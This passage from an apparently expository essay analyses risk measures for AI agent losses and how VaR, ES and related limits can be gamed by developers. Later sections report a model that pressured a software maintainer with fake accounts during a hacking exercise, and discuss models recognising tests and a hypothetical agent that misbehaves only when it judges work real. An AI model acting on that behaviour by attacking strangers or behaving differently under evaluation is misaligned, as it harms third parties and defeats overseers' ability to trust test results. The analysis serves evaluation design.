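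Isolation has to cover conversation between agents as well as shared tools and passwords. Suppose the tools and passwords alone give a β of 0.8, which looks safe. If each compromised agent can also talk an average of 0.4 others into harmful actions, and those agents spread the problem through both routes, β rises to 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. A loss distribution measured on one isolated agent therefore does not describe the same agent in a group, whichever tail measure is applied to it.

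### When spreading the risk makes it worse

Dividing work among independent agents normally reduces the risk of a very large loss, but it increases that risk for some losses with an infinite mean. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, study independent losses with the Pareto distribution P(L > x) = x^(−a) for x ≥ 1, which has an infinite mean when a ≤ 1. They prove that, when the mean is infinite, a weighted average of these losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given threshold above 1.

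Suppose a = 0.5, and a company can give all its work to one agent or half to each of two independent agents, which halves the harm from each one's failure:

| Arrangement | Chance that the loss exceeds 10,000 | 99% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1% | 10,000 |
| Two agents with half the work each | 1.41% | 20,000 |

Splitting the work between two agents halves each agent's losses, which multiplies each agent's chance of causing a loss above 10,000 by about 0.71. But either agent can now cause such a loss, so the overall chance is about 1.41 times as high. In general, dividing the work among n agents multiplies the chance of a very large loss by about n^(1−a), which is greater than 1 whenever a is less than 1.

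The result still holds when a is exactly 1. For example, a single loss then exceeds 10 with probability 10%. The average of two losses exceeds 10 whenever either exceeds 19, because the other is at least 1. The probability that at least one exceeds 19 is 1 − (18/19)², or 10.2%. The average can also exceed 10 when neither loss exceeds 19, so the total probability is higher still.

The theorem also covers rare disasters, where a loss occurs only if some event triggers it. The triggers may be separate or shared, as long as the sizes of the losses are independent of the triggers and of one another. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes extensions to losses with different distributions. For identically distributed losses with a finite mean, however, Chen and colleagues prove that the average cannot be worse at every threshold, whatever the dependence between the losses. When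 the mean is infinite, ES cannot distinguish the two arrangements because it is infinite for both.

This matters for AI because some related losses appear to have tails this heavy. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* collects estimates of a between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses. It also collects estimates below 1 for operational losses in six of eight lines of banking business, although only two of the six were significantly below 1. For cost overruns on information technology projects, a can also be 1 or less.

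Real losses are limited, however, which changes the comparison. Suppose one agent doing all the work can cause a loss of at most 1 million, and each of two agents sharing it can cause at most half of that. The 99% VaR figures stay the same, so VaR is still lower for one agent. But the 99% ES is slightly lower for two agents, at about 180,000 compared with 190,000 for one. Two agents cause losses above 10,000 more often, but they lose a total of 1 million only if both reach their maximum loss. An operator who could survive a loss of 500,000 but not one of 1 million should split the work, despite the higher VaR.

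### From thousands of tasks to billions

The per-task figures for agents A and B don't depend on how many tasks they perform. If the unit of exposure is a month's work instead, the total loss is a sum, and both tail measures change as use grows. The table shows the 99% figures for the total, divided by the number of tasks, if all tasks are independent:

| Tasks in one unit | VaR of A | ES of A | VaR of B | ES of B |
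|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 1.24 | 1.76 |
| 1 million | 0.203 | 0.204 | 0.226 | 0.231 |
| 1 billion | 0.2001 | 0.2001 | 0.2008 | 0.2009 |

VaR ranks B as safer for a single task but riskier for 1,000 tasks, because about 10% of batches that size contain a disaster. For a billion tasks, both measures are almost equal to the mean, which is 0.20 for each agent. B deletes about 100,000 databases and A deletes none, but the total harm is almost the same and highly predictable. A company that pays for all the damage might reasonably be indifferent between the agents, but the customers who lose their databases would not be. Their risk appears only in figures for a smaller unit, such as one customer's tasks over a year.

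A common shock prevents ES per task from converging to the mean as the number of tasks grows. Suppose a shared flaw has a 0.1% chance of adding a loss of 10 to every task in the month. For a billion tasks, the 99% VaR is still about 0.20 per task, but the 99% ES is 0.20 + 10 × 0.001/0.01 = 1.20. At very high volume, shared failures cause almost all the difference between ES and the mean, so testing more tasks under the same conditions reveals little about that difference.

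The entropic measure, by contrast, adds up exactly for independent tasks, so with γ = 0.001 it stays at 0.291 per task for B at any volume. For a billion tasks the total is 291 million, although the total loss has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 201 million. An aversion parameter chosen for one task is far too cautious for a total of that size. The worst-case total, 1,100 per task, is even more extreme, because it is the loss if B deletes a database on every task.

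Measures of the single worst event rise with the number of tasks. The expected worst loss for B is 16.8 in 100 tasks, about 700 in 10,000, and practically 1,100 in a million. Forecasts of the worst query likewise need to include the number of queries they cover. Frequency limits also have to account for the number of tasks, because a ceiling of 0.001% per task allows 10,000 catastrophes in a billion tasks. Limiting the expected number to one would require a rate of one in a billion, and establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion test runs without a catastrophe.

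If failure severity has an infinite mean, the VaR of the total grows roughly as the number of failures to the power 1/a. With a = 0.65, in the middle of the range for cyber losses, 1,000 times as many failures would raise the 99% VaR of the total about 41,000-fold. That growth would continue until losses approached the most the agents could destroy.

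## How each measure can be gamed

Gaming a risk measure means improving the reported figure without reducing the danger. A developer may do this deliberately, perhaps to win a contract, but it can also happen unintentionally. A team told to lower one number will tend to find the easiest way to do it, and so will an automated training process. In the password experiment described earlier, one attempt to make a model's failures easier to forecast also made leaks far more likely. Each measure leaves out some information about the losses, and what it leaves out largely determines how someone can game it.

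### Moving harm past the quantile

Value at risk (VaR) ignores the size of losses beyond the quantile. A developer can therefore meet a 99% VaR limit of 5 by replacing agent A with agent B. VaR drops from 10 to 0, the mean stays at 0.20, and expected shortfall (ES) doubles from 10 to 20. A customer who saw only the VaR would think the risk had disappeared.

A VaR limit can also misdirect developers who aren't trying to game it. Suppose an agent makes mistaken refunds on 2% of tasks, as A does, and deletes a database on 0.01%, as B does. Its 99% VaR is 10 and its 99% ES is 20.9. If the developer cuts mistaken refunds to 0.99% of tasks, VaR falls to 0, but ES remains 20.9 because the worst 1% of tasks still contains the same losses. Preventing the deletions instead would cut ES to 10 but leave VaR at 10, so a developer judged on VaR has no incentive to prevent them.

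Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, showed that a VaR limit can make the worst losses larger even when the investor dislikes risk. Their investor must keep the probability of ending below some level of wealth at or under 1%. Insurance is most expensive for the worst outcomes, so the cheapest way to comply is to insure fully against moderately bad outcomes and leave the worst 1% uninsured. Paying for that insurance leaves the investor with less money in the uninsured cases than they would have had without the limit.

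In the values behind the paper's charts, the investor starts with 1 and the floor after one year is 0.9. The limit reduces the chance of ending below the floor from about 28% to 1% and the 99% VaR from 0.55 to 0.10, but it raises the 99% ES from about 0.60 to 0.65.

Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses below the floor instead of their probability. The investor then still accepts some loss in the worst cases, but a smaller one than with no limit. In a later model by Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, investors who manage VaR tend to make markets calmer, as regulators intended, but can sometimes raise the probability of extreme losses.

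These results come from models of idealised markets, not observations of banks, although Basak and Shapiro suggest that the effect might help explain some large losses in August 1998. The same incentive arises outside financial markets whenever somebody can choose which failures to prevent and the rarest ones are the most burdensome to prevent. An AI developer may well be in that position, since requiring confirmation before every risky database command slows thousands of harmless jobs to stop one deletion.

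### Capping severity

ES and the mean depend on the sizes of the recorded losses, so a grading scale with a low maximum can make both look better. Suppose the highest grade is 10. A deleted database then counts the same as a mistaken refund, and agent B appears to lose 10 on 0.91% of tasks. Its 99% ES falls from 20 to 9.1, its mean falls from 0.20 to 0.091, and its worst case falls from 1,100 to 10. Agent A's figures don't change, so B now looks safer than A on ES and the mean, and ties with A on the worst case.

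Raising the scale's maximum may not be enough to show that B is worse. If the maximum is c, between 10 and 1,100, B's 99% ES is 9 + 0.01c, so B looks safer than A whenever c is below 100. By the mean, B looks safer whenever c is below 1,100. A narrower tail gives better protection because the deletion makes up more of it. At the 99.9% level, B's ES is 9 + 0.1c, so any maximum above 10 shows that B is worse. Changing the maximum doesn't affect either agent's 99% VaR, but only because the deletion is too rare to affect that measure at all.

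Frequency limits can be gamed near the boundaries between classes. The three-class ladder discussed earlier allowed losses above 1,000 on only 0.001% of tasks, and B failed because it exceeds that loss on 0.01%. If a grader lowered the deletion's score by 9%, from 1,100 to 1,000, the deletion would move into the class below, where the limit is 0.1%, and B would pass.

### Padding the test set

A developer can also improve the scores without changing any grades, by adding easy tasks. Doubling a test with harmless tasks halves the frequency of every failure. Agent A now fails on 1% of tasks, so its 99% VaR drops from 10 to 0. Its 99% ES remains 10 because the worst 1% of tasks are still all failures. Agent B now loses 10 on 0.45% of tasks and 1,100 on 0.005%, so its 99% ES halves from 20 to 10. Both agents now have a VaR of 0 and an ES of 10, although the worst case of each is unchanged.

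More generally, suppose a developer makes a test k times as large by adding only harmless tasks. The worst 1 − α share of the larger test contains the same cases as the worst k(1 − α) share of the original, so

ES_α(padded test) = ES_{1−k(1−α)}(original test),

provided that k(1 − α) is at most 1. The same formula holds for VaR. Padding is therefore equivalent to lowering the confidence level without announcing it. Doubling the test turns a 99% figure into a 98% one, and making it five times as large turns it into a 95% one, at which both agents have an ES of 4. A's ES resists a single doubling but not a tripling, which reduces it to 6.7.

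Padding is hard to spot when the extra tasks are merely easy or irrelevant. Anthropic's search for unauthorised access shows how much the choice of denominator can matter even when nobody is gaming the measure. The wider search covered 481 million transcripts, of which an initial scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review because they showed signs of internet access. The incident rate is one in 120 million across all the transcripts, but one in 2.3 million if only the flagged ones count. Anthropic widened the search to find more incidents, not to dilute the rate, and published both counts, but a less careful company could quote only the larger one.

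### Splitting incidents and changing the unit

Suppose B's deleted database contained the records of 110 customers, and the developer logs a separate loss of 10 for each of them. In a record of 10,000 tasks, one loss of 1,100 becomes 110 losses of 10, in addition to the 90 from mistaken refunds. If the extra entries replace harmless ones, B now has 200 losses of 10, the same as agent A. The mean is still 0.20, but the 99% ES falls from 20 to 10 and the worst case falls from 1,100 to 10.

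Splitting incidents raises B's VaR from 0 to 10, so a developer under a VaR limit would merge them instead. If A's developer recorded its 200 mistaken refunds in batches of ten, A would have 20 recorded losses of 100 each. A's 99% VaR would fall from 10 to 0, while its ES would rise from 10 to 20.

The figure reported for a real incident can depend on what is counted. On 28 July 2026, the security team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, and AISI declared one security incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that researchers had run the same hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, or 8%. Anthropic counts nine such runs out of 43 for Claude Mythos 5, or 21%. If those 43 runs are among the 122, the other models account for only one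 such run in 79. One incident, 8% and 21% are all accurate descriptions of the same events, and someone defending a particular model would have reason to choose the most favourable one.

The severity of the incident is just as open to interpretation. According to AISI (2026), in the worst run Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but caused no real-world harm. An evaluator who counts only actual damage would record zero loss for this run, even though the model tried to attack a stranger.

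Choosing a smaller unit of exposure has the same effect as padding. Suppose each task takes 100 completions, and the evaluator assigns any loss to the one completion that caused it. The other 99 are harmless, so the 99% ES per completion is the original mean, 0.20, for both agents. That is a fall by a factor of 50 for A and 100 for B. A larger unit can reverse the VaR ranking, as it did for batches of 1,000 tasks, so each developer could choose the unit that favours its own agent and still report it accurately.

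### Leaving out runs

Agent B's disaster appears about once in 10,000 test runs. If the developer removes that run as faulty, B's 99% ES falls from 20 to 9, its mean to 0.09 and its worst case to 10, so B now looks safer than A. Some runs really are faulty, because a tool crashes or a test contains an error, but looking for such errors only in the runs that went badly can make an agent look safer than it is.

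A developer can get the same result without deleting anything by repeating the whole test and publishing only the best result. A test of 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no disaster, but if the developer repeats the test five times, the chance that at least one contains no disaster is 90%.

Repeating a test also undermines the confidence limits described earlier. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks has only a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If its developer retries the 300-run test after each failed attempt, up to 20 attempts in total, the chance of a pass rises to 63%.

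An outside reviewer who sees only the finished report can't detect missing runs. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) has this limitation because the reviewers, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions, but they also call the review relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future.

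Access to the underlying records is more useful, and the search for unauthorised access gives direct evidence of this. Before METR had begun its work, Anthropic's staff were assembling records to share with it when they noticed transcripts that Anthropic's first scan had missed. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, so preparing for outside scrutiny uncovered a severe failure.

### Developers who don't bear the worst losses

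Even an accurate tail figure may not deter someone who doesn't care about extreme losses. A company with limited liability can lose only what it owns. Suppose a developer pays for the harm its agent does, but would go bankrupt if it had to pay more than 100. Agent A then costs it an average of 0.20 per task, while B costs it 0.09 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.10. The developer therefore prefers B unless a limit rules it out, because bankruptcy caps severity for the developer just as a grading scale can cap it for an evaluator.

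Limits on VaR and ES may not rule out a bet that nearly always makes a modest gain but has a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, used such a bet in a proof about a trader whose displeasure at a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself. This attitude can be rational, since a trader who ruins a bank loses only a job and a reputation.

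Suppose the bet normally gains 10, and the bank sets a 99% ES limit of 15. If the disaster has a probability a of less than 1%, the largest loss D that the limit allows is

D = [0.01 × 15 + (0.01 − a) × 10]/a.

The table assumes that the trader's displeasure is the square root of the loss.

| Probability of the disaster | Largest loss allowed | Trader's expected displeasure | Mean squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
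| 0.1% | 240 | 0.015 | 58 |
| 0.01% | 2,490 | 0.005 | 620 |
| 0.001% | 24,990 | 0.002 | 6,245 |

All three bets have an ES of exactly 15. As the disaster becomes rarer and larger, the trader's expected displeasure from it approaches zero, so the trader has almost no reason to avoid it.

The trader also has to pay for the ordinary gains, and does so by selling protection against the disaster. In many standard market models, the price of protection per unit of expected payout rises without limit as the disaster becomes worse and rarer. The expected payout here stays at about 0.25, so the trader can finance any ordinary gain by making the disaster rare enough. Armstrong and Brigo conclude that the trader can reach the same expected satisfaction with the ES limit as without it. A VaR limit at the same level is weaker, so it also fails.

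### The extension to coherent measures

*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2020) extends the result to every coherent measure ρ. It defines a ρ-arbitrage as a position that costs zero or less, has a risk of zero or less as measured by ρ, and has some chance of a gain. A limit on ρ fails to restrain a trader with limited liability if and only if the market contains such a position.

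If a position has a measured risk of zero or less, then by positive homogeneity so does a position a million times as large. If the original price was zero or less, the larger position's price is too. By subadditivity, the trader can add the larger position to existing holdings without raising their measured risk. The expected gain grows without limit, and somebody else bears the losses. This argument is a more concrete version of the earlier objection that a homogeneous measure accepts a position at any size.

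In a market where traders can buy and sell every possible payoff, a ρ-arbitrage exists for ES if some outcome's market price implies a probability at least 1/(1 − α) times the one in the risk manager's model. At the 99% level this factor is 100, the same as in the dual form of ES. If the market prices an outcome as though it were 150 times more likely than in the model, selling protection against it looks both profitable and free of risk.

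How often this happens depends on the market. When all returns follow a normal distribution, a 99% ES limit would fail only if investors could earn an unrealistically high return for the risk they took. Armstrong and Brigo examined five days of S&P 500 option prices from February 2014, taking into account the gap between buying and selling prices. Under both of their probability models, a 99% ES limit would have been ineffective on all five days. They stress that this result depends heavily on the chosen model.

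They propose a limit based on a utility function that penalises losses more than proportionally. One example is a limit on the mean squared loss. This loss rises steeply down the table above, from 2 for agent A to about 122 for agent B, so a limit of 10 would exclude B. Such limits work under broad conditions, unless the market offers a free profit with no possible loss. They depend on a sound numerical scale even more than ES does, because squaring a loss also magnifies any error in its grade.

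### Does the argument apply to AI developers?

A small company whose AI agent could destroy far more than the company is worth has much the same reason as the trader to be indifferent to extreme losses, because customers or strangers would bear most of the harm.

The market assumptions fit AI development less well. In the proofs, a trader can choose almost any combination of gains and losses, and buy or sell unlimited quantities at a fixed price. A developer can't order an agent that fails a tenth as often and does ten times as much harm, and no market pays developers more for making disasters rarer and worse. The nearest equivalent is probably granting a permission, such as letting an agent delete databases without confirmation. This saves a little time on thousands of tasks and adds a small chance of a very large loss, the kind of bet Armstrong and Brigo describe. Adding deployments can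 also multiply both revenue and the harm from a flaw they share.

The strength of the argument against ES limits also depends on whether the loss L counts benefits. If L measures only harm, it is never negative and its ES is zero only when the agent is harmless, so no harmful ρ-arbitrage can exist. A 99% ES limit of 15 then keeps the average harm from disasters that occur on fewer than 1% of tasks to at most 0.15 per task, although it still allows a loss of 150,000 on one task in a million. The argument is much stronger if L is incremental, so that savings on routine work offset harm. The results are therefore a good reason not to let savings offset harm in a tail limit, but they don't prove that ES limits are useless for AI.

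### Limits that apply continuously

The original results apply the limit once, to the final outcome, but banks check their positions at least daily. *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) therefore models a risk manager who reapplies the limit at every moment, assuming each time that the trader's current position will stay the same for a fixed period. For a trader who can hold only shares and cash, VaR and ES limits then work, provided that the share's Sharpe ratio (its expected return above the interest rate, divided by its volatility) is below a certain constant.

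In the paper's numerical example, the risk manager uses a 99% ES and looks 30 trading days ahead. With an interest rate of zero, the constant is about 7.7, far above the share's Sharpe ratio of 0.6, so the limit works. The constant depends on the confidence level, the period and the interest rate, but not on the size of the limit. Once the limit works, its size determines how many shares the trader may hold. Reproducing the dangerous bet would require buying or selling huge numbers of shares as the disaster approached, and the limit prevents this.

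The protection disappears if the trader can buy derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the share price. A single contract can contain the whole bet, including its rare, enormous loss, and still satisfy the limit today. If the market moves and the contract is about to reach the limit, the trader exchanges it for another that is well within the limit. Armstrong and colleagues suggest utility-based limits or stress tests for such traders.

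An operator can apply the same reasoning to an agent's permissions. Checking the remaining risk throughout a run should help when harm builds up through many small actions, such as a long series of refunds, because the operator can stop the agent partway. It helps much less when one irreversible command can do all the damage. As with the derivative, the danger may be almost invisible until the command runs.

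### Systems that recognise tests

All the measures in the preceding sections are calculated from recorded losses. If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, those losses don't reflect how it behaves in real use. Suppose agent B deletes databases only when it judges that its work is real. The evaluator will then record losses of 10 on 0.9% of tasks, a 99% ES of 9 and a worst case of 10, however many runs they do. Changing α or replacing ES with another measure won't help, because an agent that never deletes anything could produce the same test results.

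Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Evaluators can therefore obtain very few runs of that kind in which the model doesn't suspect a test. The figure doesn't show that the suspicion made the model behave better, that the model was confident it was being tested, or how often it has the same thought during ordinary work. If it suspects a test almost as often during ordinary work, the suspicion can't explain much of a difference in behavior between testing and use.

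Suppose, pessimistically, that only the 4% of runs without any suspicion reveal how a model behaves in real use. If a test of 10,000 runs finds no failures, only 400 of those runs are then informative. The upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.75%, and if no loss can exceed 1,100, the limit on the 99% ES rises from 33 to 825. Even this calculation assumes that the 400 runs are typical, but they may be the ones with the least opportunity for harm.

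cheema reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, awareness of a test shaped the model's choices in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no information about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Correcting a loss distribution would require both. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

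A model that thinks it is in a simulation may behave worse, so it isn't obvious in which direction that belief biases a measurement. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's hacking exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so a mistaken belief about being tested can't fully explain its behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

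Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation. This also prevents one form of selective reporting. If a model mentions the possibility of a test in 96% of runs, evaluators who excused the failures in those runs would excuse almost all of them.

Good results are harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either could explain a lower attack rate, but only improved training would make the models safer in use.

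### Measures, routes and safeguards

The table shows what an evaluator would record for agent B under each kind of gaming. The difference between the two rows of true figures shows the effect of replacing A with B.

| What the evaluator records | Mean | 99% VaR | 99% ES | Share of losses above 1,000 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, true figures | 0.20 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Agent B, true figures | 0.20 | 0 | 20 | 0.01% | 1,100 |
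| B with severity capped at 10 | 0.091 | 0 | 9.1 | 0% | 10 |
| B with the test doubled by harmless tasks | 0.10 | 0 | 10 | 0.005% | 1,100 |
| B with the deletion split into 110 losses | 0.20 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| B measured per completion, with 100 to a task | 0.002 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0001% | 1,100 |
| B with the disaster left out, or avoided only in tests | 0.09 | 0 | 9 | 0% | 10 |

The worst case is the only measure that can't be gamed by padding or a change of unit, but a cap, a split or a missing run can still game it. B's VaR looks hard to game only because it is already zero.

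Fixed task weights protect against padding the test with easy tasks. Suppose the evaluator announces beforehand that refunds will count for 99% of the result and database maintenance for 1%. Adding 10,000 harmless refund tasks then makes no difference, provided the evaluator recognizes them as a separate, easier kind of task that has no weight. The weights protect less against padding within a kind. If the developer doubled the number of maintenance tasks by adding jobs that never touch the database, B's measured deletion rate on maintenance would halve, and its 99% ES would fall from 20 to 14.5. Somebody other than the developer should therefore choose the individual tasks as well as the weights.

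An uncapped severity scale protects against grading a disaster as an ordinary mistake, but it also makes checking the highest grades by hand more important. If the scale must have a maximum, the evaluator can publish how many cases reached it and describe each one. The evaluator should also state the unit of exposure in advance and count all the harm from one cause in one run as a single loss.

Selective reporting is harder when someone outside the developer chooses the tests, especially if the evaluator registers the number of runs beforehand and records every run that starts. The developer can still exclude a faulty run but has to explain why, and a reviewer with access to the transcripts can check whether harmless runs with the same fault were kept.

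None of this reliably prevents an AI system from recognizing that it is being tested. Realistic tests may make recognition less likely, but an evaluator can't be sure that they have. Scoring forecasts against later losses adds evidence from real use, but that evidence arrives slowly for rare disasters. For irreversible harm, removing the permission that makes it possible is safer than trusting any test result, because an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it even when it knows that nobody is testing it.
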